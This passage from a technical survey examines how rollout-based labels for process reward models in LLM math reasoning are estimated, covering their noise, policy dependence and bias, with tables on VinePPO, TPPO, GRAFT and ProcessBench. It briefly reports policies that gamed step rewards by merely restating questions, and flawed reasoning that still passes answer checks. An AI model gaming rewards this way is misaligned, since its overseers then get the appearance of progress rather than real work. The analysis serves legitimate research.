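The variance formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation of 0.18 for a label from eight rollouts when V = 0.5. A label of 0.5 is therefore consistent with true values from roughly 0.15 to 0.85, or two standard deviations either way.

Advantage estimates are noisier than value estimates. An advantage is the difference between two values, and if the two estimates are independent, their variances add. With both values near 0.5 and K = 8, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.18 = 0.25. In the running example, step a raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. If we estimate each value from eight rollouts, the measured advantage of step a will be negative 14% of the time and exactly zero another 14% of the time.

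To make an advantage A equal to two standard deviations, we need

K = 4 × [V(1 − V) + V′(1 − V′)] / A²

rollouts at each of the two prefixes, where V and V′ are the values before and after the step.

| Value before and after the step | Advantage | Rollouts needed at each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 148 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 220 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | about 800 |

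Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it, so raw rollout counts are a poor way to measure the small effect of a typical step in a long solution.

A verifier can be trained with fewer completions per step, because it gives similar prefixes similar scores and so averages over the noise in their labels. Many prefixes are also easy to label. In a 2025 paper on structural priors, Sun and colleagues built a dataset with eight completions per step and found that the estimated values clustered near 0 and 1, where the noise is smallest. The true values are probably somewhat less extreme, since noise pushes some estimates to 0/8 or 8/8.

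### More solutions or more rollouts per prefix

A fixed sampling budget can go towards more solutions, which give more prefixes to label, or towards more rollouts from each prefix. Setlur and colleagues varied the ratio of the two while increasing the total amount of data. They judged each resulting verifier by how well it guided beam search with 128 beams for Gemma 9B on MATH. With a small budget, it was better to have more solutions than rollouts per prefix, but the opposite was true with a larger budget.

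The small-budget result is consistent with simple averaging. With B rollouts and K at each prefix, there are B/K labelled prefixes, and each label has variance V(1 − V)/K. If the verifier in effect averages the labels of prefixes with similar values, the variance of that average is V(1 − V)/B, whatever K is. Raising K then reduces the number of prefixes without lowering the variance. The argument fails once new solutions to the same problems mostly repeat old ones, or once the verifier memorises individual labels. Either could explain why less noisy labels worked better at larger budgets.

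For their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used 20 rollouts per prefix and collected over 300,000 labelled prefixes for each policy, or about six million rollouts. They also trained on equal numbers of prefixes with estimated values above and below 0.5. Balancing by the outcomes of single solutions would have distorted the targets, as the previous section showed, but balancing by an average of 20 rollouts distorts them much less because the average depends mostly on the prefix and little on chance.

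The number of rollouts can also vary from prefix to prefix, as in Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS) by Ma and colleagues. AMCS starts with six rollouts and sorts them into three groups by their length and by the probability the model assigned to their text. It computes a confidence interval for each group's success rate and adds new rollouts to the group with the widest interval. It stops when the uncertainty falls below a set threshold or the total reaches 32 rollouts.

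AMCS used 20 rollouts on average for prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 7 for those below 0.2 or above 0.8. This is close to the ratio given by the variance formula, since V(1 − V) is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. Ma and colleagues present this as fewer rollouts than the fixed 16 they attribute to Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, but both of those methods used eight. AMCS therefore used almost as many rollouts as they did on the clear prefixes and more than twice as many on the uncertain ones.

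Stopping early also biases the labels. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.3, and a simplified rule stops if the first six rollouts all fail and otherwise continues to 32. The rule stops early 12% of the time and records a zero, so the labels average 0.27. This bias is small, and using a fixed K avoids it.

The AMCS data consists of about 200,000 solutions. With beam search, a verifier trained on this data brought Llama 3.2 3B to an average of 24.7% over four sets of competition problems, compared with 21.6% for a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data and 21.3% for one trained on PRM800K. With tree search, the AMCS verifier reached 23.8% and the PRM800K verifier 23.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling, because the training problems, the solutions and in some cases the underlying model also differ. One of the four test sets is MATH500, which Ma and colleagues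 name as a source of their training problems, so the MATH500 scores are not a fair test.

### Getting more out of eight rollouts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the fraction of successes among K rollouts from a prefix has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the prefix's success probability based on those K outcomes. Improvement therefore has to come from changing how the verifier uses the labels or from additional information.

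Sun and colleagues' 2025 paper tried changing how the verifier uses the labels. They sampled 15 solutions per MATH problem, 180,000 in all, and ran eight rollouts per step, which gives nine possible labels. The verifier predicts a probability for each label, and its score is the mean of that distribution. In one version, the training target is a bell curve centred on the observed fraction f, with variance f(1 − f)/8, so a label of 5/8 also gives some weight to 4/8 and 6/8. They tested the verifiers on MATH500.

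| Verifier's base model | Task | Single-number score | Bell-curve target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Best of 128 solutions | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Beam search, 8 beams | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Best of 128 solutions | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Beam search, 8 beams | 56.0% | 56.0% |

The gains are between zero and two points and need no extra rollouts. But the variance formula gives zero when f is 0 or 1, so the target treats 0/8 as certain, even though a prefix with a value of 0.2 produces it 17% of the time. The confidence intervals in AMCS avoid this because they keep some width even when every rollout fails.

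The same experiments hint at the effect of label noise. A Qwen2.5-Math verifier trained only on finished solutions, whose labels have no sampling noise, was slightly better than the step-trained one at choosing among 128 solutions (31.2% against 30.6%). Sun and colleagues suspect that noise in the intermediate labels lowered the step-trained verifier's score. In beam search, which requires scoring unfinished solutions, the step-trained verifier did much better (56.0% against 45.8%).

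The 2026 paper looks for additional information and finds it in rollouts that the dataset already contains. The value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that follow it, so the eight rollouts from the next prefix of the same solution also give an unbiased estimate for the current one. Sun and colleagues combine the two estimates:

new label = c × (estimate at this prefix) + (1 − c) × (estimate at the next prefix)

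The second estimate is noisier because it also depends on which next step the policy sampled. Its variance is the average sampling variance at the next prefix plus the variance of the next prefix's value. In the running example, the estimate for the bare problem has variance 0.4 × 0.6 / 8 = 0.03. The estimate from the next prefix has an average sampling variance of 0.025. The choice between a and b moves the value 0.2 above or below its mean, which adds 0.04, for a total of 0.065. The best weight, c = 0.68, reduces the variance to 0.021, about what 12 rollouts from the bare problem would give.

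The best weight depends on values that are not known in advance. Sun and colleagues approximate it from the verifier's predictions, try a list of candidate weights, and keep the original label if none appears to reduce the variance. In their simulation, eight rollouts with this method are about as effective as ten without it.

They tested this on MATH500 with another dataset of 180,000 solutions. A DeepSeekMath verifier's accuracy at choosing the best of 32 solutions rose from 23.6% to 25.8%, a difference of 11 problems out of 500, while a Qwen2.5-Math verifier stayed at 29.0%. In beam search, the DeepSeekMath verifier gained 0.8 points and the Qwen2.5-Math verifier gained 1.4. The DeepSeekMath verifier also reached 25.8% at 32 solutions with a fixed weight of 0.9, so searching for the best weight may matter less than combining the estimates at all.

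The method works only if the policy that writes the solutions also completes them. If another model wrote the solutions and always began with step a, the next prefix would give a value of 0.6 for the bare problem instead of the correct 0.4. Combining estimates also shrinks the differences between neighbouring labels. Subtracting the new label from the estimate at the next prefix gives c times the original difference, so advantages should be computed from the original estimates. Increasing the effective rollouts from eight to ten only reduces the standard deviation of a label near 0.5 from 0.18 to 0.16, while detecting an advantage of 0.05 takes about 800 rollouts.

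## How the estimate changes with the policy that finishes the solution

More rollouts bring a label closer to the value of a prefix under the rollout policy. But people often use the resulting verifier with a different policy, and further sampling from the first policy does nothing to close the gap between the two. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error of a step score f as a sum:

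f(s) − V^π₂(s) = [f(s) − V^π₁(s)] + [V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s)]

Here π₁ is the rollout policy and π₂ is the policy that uses the scores. The first bracket is the verifier's error, which better data or training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two policies' chances of success, and it remains even if the verifier is perfect. If π₁ is the stronger model from the earlier example, a perfect verifier scores step b at 0.8, which is 0.6 too high for the original policy.

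Qiao and colleagues looked for both errors in a verifier built on InternVL3-8B, an image-and-text model. On held-out prefixes from a familiar dataset, labelled using the original rollouts, the errors centred on zero. When a model with 2 billion parameters wrote 16 completions from each prefix instead, the scores were too high, and more so on unfamiliar problems. The larger error on unfamiliar problems probably combines the effect of changing the policy with the verifier's own error, which also grew on such problems. They propose training several verifiers and giving more weight to those with the lowest scores for a prefix. This assumes that the policy in use is weaker than the rollout policy. If it is stronger, the scores are already too low and the correction lowers them further.

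Whether an inflated score does harm depends on how it is used. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of values also preserves the ranking of candidates, so best-of-N still picks the same one. But inflation does change decisions that treat the score as a probability, such as how many samples to draw. The original policy needs 14 completions after b to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the score of 0.8 were its true success rate, two would be enough, but two completions include a correct one only 36% of the time.

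### A sound step and a flawed step under three policies

Setlur and colleagues illustrate how the estimate depends on the rollout policy with one correct and one incorrect step. A weak policy rarely succeeds from either step, a strong one succeeds from both, and one of intermediate strength succeeds only from the correct step. The table gives made-up values for such a case. It also shows how many rollouts per step would make the difference equal to two standard deviations, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

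| Policy that finishes | Value after sound step | Value after flawed step | Difference | Rollouts needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 390 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | about 300 |

The flaw makes little difference to the weak policy, which would probably fail anyway, or to the strong policy, which usually repairs it. Each of the six values is correct for its own policy.

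If steps were valued under the best possible policy, every prefix of a written solution would have a value of 1, because that policy can always declare the earlier work wrong, start again and reach the correct answer. This standard is more useful where steps can't be undone, as in the Game of 24, where a player who has used up the wrong numbers can't get them back.

Two policies can also rank the same steps differently. Suppose one step sets up an algebraic solution and another a geometric one. A policy that is good at algebra will have a higher value after the first, while one that is good at geometry may have a higher value after the second. In that case, rescaling one policy's scores cannot reproduce the other's.

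### The best-of-K formula

One family of stronger policies does keep the order. A best-of-K policy samples K completions from a prefix and keeps the best one. If a perfect answer checker makes the choice and the samples are independent, the best-of-N formula from the first section gives the policy's value at any prefix:

V_K = 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ

Here V is the original policy's value at that prefix. The next table shows a step that raises the original policy's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2.

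| K | Value before the step | Value after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The gain is largest at K = 6 and then shrinks, because a policy with enough attempts succeeds with or without the step. The slope of V_K with respect to V is K(1 − V)ᴷ⁻¹. For K = 8, the slope is above 1 when V is below about 0.26, so best-of-8 magnifies differences between poor prefixes. At higher V the slope is below 1, and best-of-8 compresses differences between better prefixes.

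Two prefixes keep their order under any K because V_K always rises with V, but the order of two gains can change. For example, under the original policy, a step that raises V from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 0.10, less than the 0.15 gained by a step that raises V from 0.50 to 0.65. Under best-of-8, the first step gains 0.39 and the second gains 0.004. This change in order matters when choosing a prover policy to guide a base policy, which is how Setlur and colleagues use the formula.

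A learned verifier, rather than a perfect checker, usually has to choose among the K solutions. If it picks at random, the best-of-K policy has value V for any K. If it is better than random but makes mistakes, the value is between V and V_K.

### Hard labels are best-of-K values

Math-Shepherd's hard label for a step is 1 if any completion from that step reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. With eight completions, the label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)⁸, which is the best-of-8 value, V₈. A verifier trained on these labels with cross-entropy or squared error therefore learns V₈ instead of V. A prefix with a value of 0.05 has an average label of 0.34, and one with a value of 0.3 has an average label of 0.94.

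K affects only the noise in soft labels, but with hard labels it also determines what the verifier learns. For the first of these prefixes, increasing K from 8 to 32 leaves the average soft label at 0.05 but raises the average hard label from 0.34 to 0.81. Hard labels computed with different K therefore estimate value under different policies, even when the same model generates the completions.

In principle, anyone who knows K can recover the original value by inverting the formula:

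V = 1 − (1 − V₈)^(1/8)

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a value of 0.08, and a score of 0.9 to a value of 0.25. But every prefix with a value above 0.44 has a score above 0.99, so small errors in the score make these prefixes impossible to tell apart. In the running example, step a scores 0.999 and step b scores 0.83.

Hard labels also amplify the answer checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten, and all eight completions sampled from a prefix are wrong. The soft label averages 0.1, but the hard label averages 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, because it is 1 if the checker accepts any of the eight.

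Under a single policy, the value of a prefix is the average of the values after its possible next steps. Best-of-K values lack this property because the K attempts start afresh at every prefix. In the running example, eight attempts at the bare problem can include some that start with a and some that start with b, and at least one succeeds 98% of the time. Eight attempts after b all start with b, so the average of V₈ over the two first steps is only 0.92. Subtracting successive best-of-K values therefore makes the policy's own steps look harmful on average. For the same reason, a hard label can't be pooled with the next prefix's label to reduce noise, the way Sun and colleagues pool soft labels.

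A different cut-off gives a different curve. If a step needs at least four successes in eight to count as correct, a gets a positive label 83% of the time and b only 6% of the time. (Which cut-off is best for finding actual errors is a separate question.)

### When training changes the policy

If a verifier stays fixed during reinforcement learning, its estimates soon become outdated because the policy changes. In the running example, suppose training makes the policy choose a 90% of the time and also improves its later steps, so that it succeeds 70% of the time after a and 50% after b. The value of the bare problem is now 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

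| Step | Advantage under the old policy | Advantage under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| b | −0.20 | −0.18 |

The old verifier still ranks the two steps correctly, but its reward for step a is now ten times the correct one. The effect of this error depends on how training uses the score. If the old value is only a baseline subtracted from the real outcome, the gradient is still correct on average but noisier. If differences between old values replace the outcome as the reward, the policy trains on the wrong quantity.

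Choudhury retrains the step verifier each round and limits how far the policy can move from the previous round's policy. A variant that learns from expert demonstrations also keeps the transitions from earlier rounds, but samples a new next action for each one from the latest policy. The old transitions remain valid because the environment's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose it.

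*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) addresses the same drift in a method that stores Q-values in the language model's own parameters. Each policy update then moves the learning target, which makes training unstable, so the model learns only the change relative to the previous policy.

A verifier for a separate policy does not go out of date in this way, because that policy stays fixed. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models against such verifiers. Within a few training steps, the models were stronger than the policy that had supplied the rollouts, but the verifiers still helped. The team could not test updating the rollout policy during training, but expected that to help more.

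### Fresh rollouts in place of a value network

PPO usually handles a changing policy by training its value network alongside it, on the outcomes of the latest solutions. *VinePPO*, which Kazemnejad and colleagues first posted in 2024, tests how good such a network is. They estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 rollouts, which gives a standard deviation of at most 0.03. They then sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network ranked the best one highest. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the network identified the best step at close to the chance rate of one in five for most of training, and improved only slightly.

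These networks looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in value. But if most of that variance lies between easy and hard problems, a network can score well by recognising hard problems, even if it can't tell two next steps apart. The networks' errors also grew later in solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the networks memorised early steps, which look alike across solutions, and generalised poorly to later steps, which vary more.

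VinePPO removes the value network. At every training iteration, it samples nine rollouts from each prefix with the current policy and uses the fraction that succeed as V. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage, computed from these values. The policy does not train on the extra rollouts. Because the rollouts come from the current policy, the estimates of V are unbiased for that policy, however few rollouts are sampled.

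These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while the network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. An estimate from nine rollouts is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can't be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Most prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where a few rollouts are enough for an accurate estimate.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with a larger gap on MATH. Using nine rollouts also worked better than one or three. It took longer per training step but needed fewer steps, as measured on MATH:

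| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, time per training step | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| VinePPO, time per training step | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to reach it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, VinePPO needed a ninth as many steps, but each took 4.75 times as long on average. That would make training only 1.9 times faster, so the average step times do not account for the reported factor of 3. VinePPO also saves the memory used by the value network, which was 112 GB for a 7B model.

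The solutions in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. For a solution with ten equal steps, nine rollouts from each of the nine unfinished prefixes take about 40 times as many tokens as the solution itself. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to steps, gives an average length of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1's solutions to one set of competition problems. At that length, scoring one solution this way would take over 900,000 tokens.

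### Value models that cost less than rollouts

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Math-Shepherd, tried to repair the value network instead. They ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points along a solution and checked whether PPO's network predicted the direction of each change in value. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. This agrees with the earlier VinePPO result, though the model is newer and the test is different.

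TPPO uses a property of log-odds, log(V / (1 − V)). By Bayes' rule, a step a changes the log-odds of success by

log [ P(a | s, correct) / P(a | s, incorrect) ]

The two probabilities are how often the policy takes the step in solutions that end correctly and in those that end incorrectly. In the running example, step a begins 75% of correct solutions and 33% of incorrect ones, a ratio of 2.25. Before any step is taken, the odds of a correct solution are 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6, which is the value after a.

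The network in Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains only on final outcomes and needs no extra rollouts. "Tracking" refers to changes along a solution. To follow a policy across training updates, the network has to keep training on new outcomes.

TPPO raised the average score on a set of mathematics tests from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4B model. Better estimates of how individual steps change the value probably explain only part of this gain. With the policy held fixed, TPPO's network predicted the direction of a change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network trained with the same loss. Excluding the changes that were hardest to measure raised these figures only to 53.9% and 51.1%. Accuracy on the sign of the full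 advantage improved much more, by 15 to 20 percentage points over PPO at later checkpoints. The full advantage was the final outcome minus the current value, so a more accurate level of V can improve it even if estimates of step-to-step changes remain poor.

A value model can also get information about the current policy from examples. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, give the model several other solutions that the policy wrote for the same problem, each with its outcome. The average outcome of these solutions estimates the value of the problem before any of the solution is written, and the model can compare the prefix with solutions that proceed similarly. The researchers first train the model on stored solutions, then use it to improve a policy with a small amount of new data.

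The examples must not include the solution being scored. If they do, the model can copy that solution's outcome R as the value V of every prefix, which makes the advantage R − V zero everywhere. When Manvi and colleagues trained a model with the scored solution among the examples, its training loss fell to zero, but its token scores on new data did not correlate with those of the version trained with that solution excluded.

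*$V_0$* (2026) applies the same idea to the value of a problem before any solution steps. Its value model takes the policy as an explicit input, in the form of examples of the policy's behaviour, so the model does not need to be updated every time the policy changes.

### Merging an agent's rollouts into a graph

Agents offer a further source of current estimates, because different runs often pass through the same state. Two runs of a household game may both reach the kitchen with a mug in hand, for example. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, use this in a method called GRAFT. It merges all the runs for a task into one graph, with a node for each distinct state and an edge for each action. The final nodes have value 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then works backwards, setting each node's value to the average value of the nodes that followed it, weighted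 by how often each one did. The advantage of an action is the value of the node it led to minus the value of the node it left. (GRAFT also discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, which the example below ignores.)

Suppose four runs start at S. Two go straight to D, one reaches D through C, and one goes to L and fails. Two of the three runs that pass through D succeed, including the one that came through C, so the value of D is 2/3. The value of C is also 2/3, even though the only run through it succeeded, because the estimate for C uses all three runs that continue from D. The value of S is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. Going from S to D therefore has an advantage of about +0.17, even in the run that later failed. GRPO, a common training method that compares each run's outcome with the group average, would give every action in that failed run a negative advantage.

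All the runs come from the current batch, so no separate verifier can go out of date. The calculation took 0.43% of training time. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, success rose from 72.8% to 97.4% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 82.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with GRPO figures taken from earlier papers. GraphGPO, an earlier method that also uses a graph, had reached 92.7% on ALFWorld and 78.7% on WebShop.

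These gains also depend on how GRAFT rescales the advantages of the actions taken from each node so that they have a common mean and spread. A simplified version of the method reached 96.1% on ALFWorld with this rescaling, but without it the score was 71.3%, slightly below GRPO. Merging assumes that the agent's chance of success depends only on the state of the game. But two agents in the same room may have different histories, and one may have already learned where the mug is.

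### What a restart restores

VinePPO restarts from a prefix by giving its text back to the model. Matteson (2026) found in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* that this only approximately restores the internal state in which the model originally wrote the next token. The hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on how it splits up the text and which other requests it handles at the same time, and each order rounds slightly differently.

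Matteson tested tokens in GSM8K solutions where the model had almost chosen a different token. He sampled four completions after the original token and four after the runner-up, and took the difference in success rate as the original token's credit. In the main experiment, restarting from text instead of the saved internal state changed the sign of the credit in 33.8% of eligible cases. Repeating the saved-state run changed it in 15.1%. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and only 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively, were full reversals. Software that fixes the order of the additions removed all the differences.

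The average shift in credit was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rounding differences may occasionally change a sampled token and send the completion on a different course, much as drawing a new sample would. Estimates that average over many tokens, as VinePPO's do, should therefore be safe. Lists of "critical" tokens are less reliable. Of the tokens that passed a threshold in either the text or the saved-state run, 68% passed in both, compared with 84% for two saved-state runs.

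For agents, the text may omit facts that determine whether an action succeeds. Zhang distinguishes giving the text back to the model, restoring the model's internal state, and restoring the outside environment, and proves that text histories alone can leave even the sign of a step's credit undetermined. Suppose an agent can see whether an account is type 0 or type 1, but the log omits this. The agent always presses the button with the matching number and always succeeds. Button 1 might work on every account and button 0 only on type 0, which would make button 1 better on average, or button 0 might work on every account and button 1 only on type 1, which would make button 0 better. The log is the same in both cases, so collecting more of it will not help. New rollouts can settle the question, but only if they start from the original environment. If the agent deleted a file after the prefix,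 someone has to restore it before the rollouts begin.

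## A promising step and a correct step are different things

The labels described so far estimate a step's value, which is the chance that the policy writing the rest of the solution will succeed. Whether the step is correct doesn't depend on the policy. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before it. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can check this from the problem and the steps so far.

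As a solution grows, the label of its prefix can change only once, from correct to incorrect, because later steps don't remove an earlier error. The prefix's value, however, can fall after an error and recover when the policy corrects it in a later step.

Researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that estimate how promising a step is and for models that judge whether it is correct, so two such models can disagree about a step without either being wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the name for a model of step correctness, but notes that some papers mean a model that behaves like a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, published the same month, uses it in the value-function sense.

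### Four steps on which value and correctness disagree

Take a problem that a policy solves 40% of the time. The table gives made-up values for four steps it might write.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid step that the policy can't build on | Yes | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| The right method, with a slip that the policy usually repairs later | No | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
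| A restatement of the question | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A flawed last step that gives the right answer | No | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.60 |

A correct change of variables may lead to an integral that the policy can't solve. The step's low value then accurately predicts the policy's poor chance of success, but doesn't show that the step is wrong. Rollout labels can therefore be wrong about whether a step is correct, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of these errors to the limits of the model that writes the completions.

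The step with the slip has a higher value than its correctness would justify, because the value includes credit for choosing the right method and for a correction that has not happened yet.

A restatement is correct but useless, so labelers have to decide how to grade it. In PRM800K, the set of human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a step was "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) similarly has a middle grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but add little.

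Restatements are a particular problem when step scores serve as rewards. A strong policy that solves a problem 95% of the time will still do so after a restatement, so a reward equal to the step's value under that policy is 0.95 for each restatement. Setlur and colleagues found that training on the values of strong policies produced models that only rephrased the question. A pure correctness reward has the same weakness, since it would be 1 for every restatement, whereas the advantage of a restatement is zero.

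Right answers from flawed reasoning are harder to deal with, because the answer check returns 1 for them. More rollouts don't help, and some of the successful ones will have the same fault. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team had people check the reasoning in a sample of right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same team, reported the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning for twelve open models.

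| Right answers with a flawed step | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 5.1% | 11.9% | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Twelve open models | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on grade-school problems, but barely better than a coin toss on the hardest set. This supports Uesato and colleagues' caution about their finding, which came from grade-school mathematics, that outcome-trained verifiers agree with human step labels.

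### How people judge correctness

PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The labelers knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase, they stopped at the first bad step. They mostly labeled wrong solutions that the current verifier scored highly, chosen because the verifier must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

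*Let's Verify Step by Step* measured how much worse a verifier performs when its training labels count right answers reached by bad reasoning as successes. The team used its large verifier in place of human labelers and trained small verifiers on the same solutions with different labels. The small verifiers trained on step labels were best at choosing among 500 solutions. For those trained on one label per solution, labels from the large verifier worked better than labels from checking the final answer. The team attributes this difference to the large verifier's ability to reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

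ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or declare the solution correct if there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from the four sets in the table above. It covers only the earliest error because the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 and then does valid algebra with it, the later steps follow logically but rely on a wrong value.

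The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A verifier that accepts everything gets 0% on the solutions with an error, so its score is zero.

The correctness of a step may not depend on a policy, but it can still be hard to establish. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and required three of them to agree on each solution. When the first three disagreed, they added a fourth or fifth, and they discarded the solution if there were still not three who agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. For the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept, the first three annotators had agreed only 48% of the time.

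Whether a step counts as correct also depends on convention. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels steps by translating them into the proof language Lean, marks the first step that is not justified. The paper suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench but did not test the idea directly. The method also marked one sound step as wrong because the translation named a library result in a form that Lean did not accept.

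### Finding errors and ranking answers

Zhang and colleagues compared step labels from three sources, which were completions, a language model, and human annotators. They collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen models, and gave each step a hard label based on eight completions. They also used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge the same steps. The human labels came from PRM800K, and the open Math-Shepherd data provided a further comparison.

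A 7-billion-parameter verifier was trained on each dataset. The table gives the verifiers' ProcessBench scores. The last column gives the average accuracy on seven test sets when the verifier picked one of eight solutions by the product of its step scores.

| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
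| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the team's three main sources of labels, human annotation was the best for finding errors, even though it supplied the fewest labels, and rollouts were the worst. In best-of-8, the order was reversed.

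The results by difficulty fit the distinction between value and correctness. On GSM8K, the team's rollout labels performed best. The completing model solves most of those problems unless a step has gone wrong, so "some completion succeeds" and "no error so far" nearly coincide. They differ more on OlympiadBench, where the verifier trained on the team's rollouts found an error in 59% of the error-free solutions, compared with 13% for the one trained on human labels and 3% for the one trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if many correct steps had received a label of zero because all eight completions failed.

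The reversal in best-of-8 comes from what each test counts as a success. Suppose that six of eight solutions have wrong answers and the other two reach the right answer through a flawed step. A perfect judge of correctness finds an error in all eight, so it has to choose at random and picks a right answer one time in four. A good value model picks one of the two solutions with the right answer. Best-of-8 counts that as a success, but ProcessBench counts accepting either solution as a failure because of the flawed step.

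Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. The verifier trained on their rollouts located the error in 22.2% of these solutions, compared with 26.2% for the one trained on the judge's labels and 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. These figures are averages over the four problem sets, and GSM8K has only seven such solutions.

However, the best-of-8 differences are small. The verifier trained on rollouts led the human-trained one by 4.8 points on one test set, Minerva Math, and by less than 0.4 points on average over the other six. All four verifiers did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

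Part of the problem was multiplying the step scores. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, their product is a reasonable estimate of the probability that all the steps are correct. But successive values all predict the same event, a correct final answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. A solution with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 has a product of 0.22, while one with values of 0.6 and 0.7 has a product of 0.42, even though it is less likely to be right. Using only the last step's score raised the accuracy of the verifier trained on rollouts from 65.9% to 66.7%, just above the majority vote. The human-trained verifier fell slightly, from 64.9% to 64.7%.

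### Stricter thresholds and consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues found, using three million examples, that requiring more successful rollouts before calling a step correct made results worse, although it is an obvious remedy if rollout labels are too lenient about errors. The ProcessBench score fell from 40.2 when one success in eight was enough to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed, and best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%.

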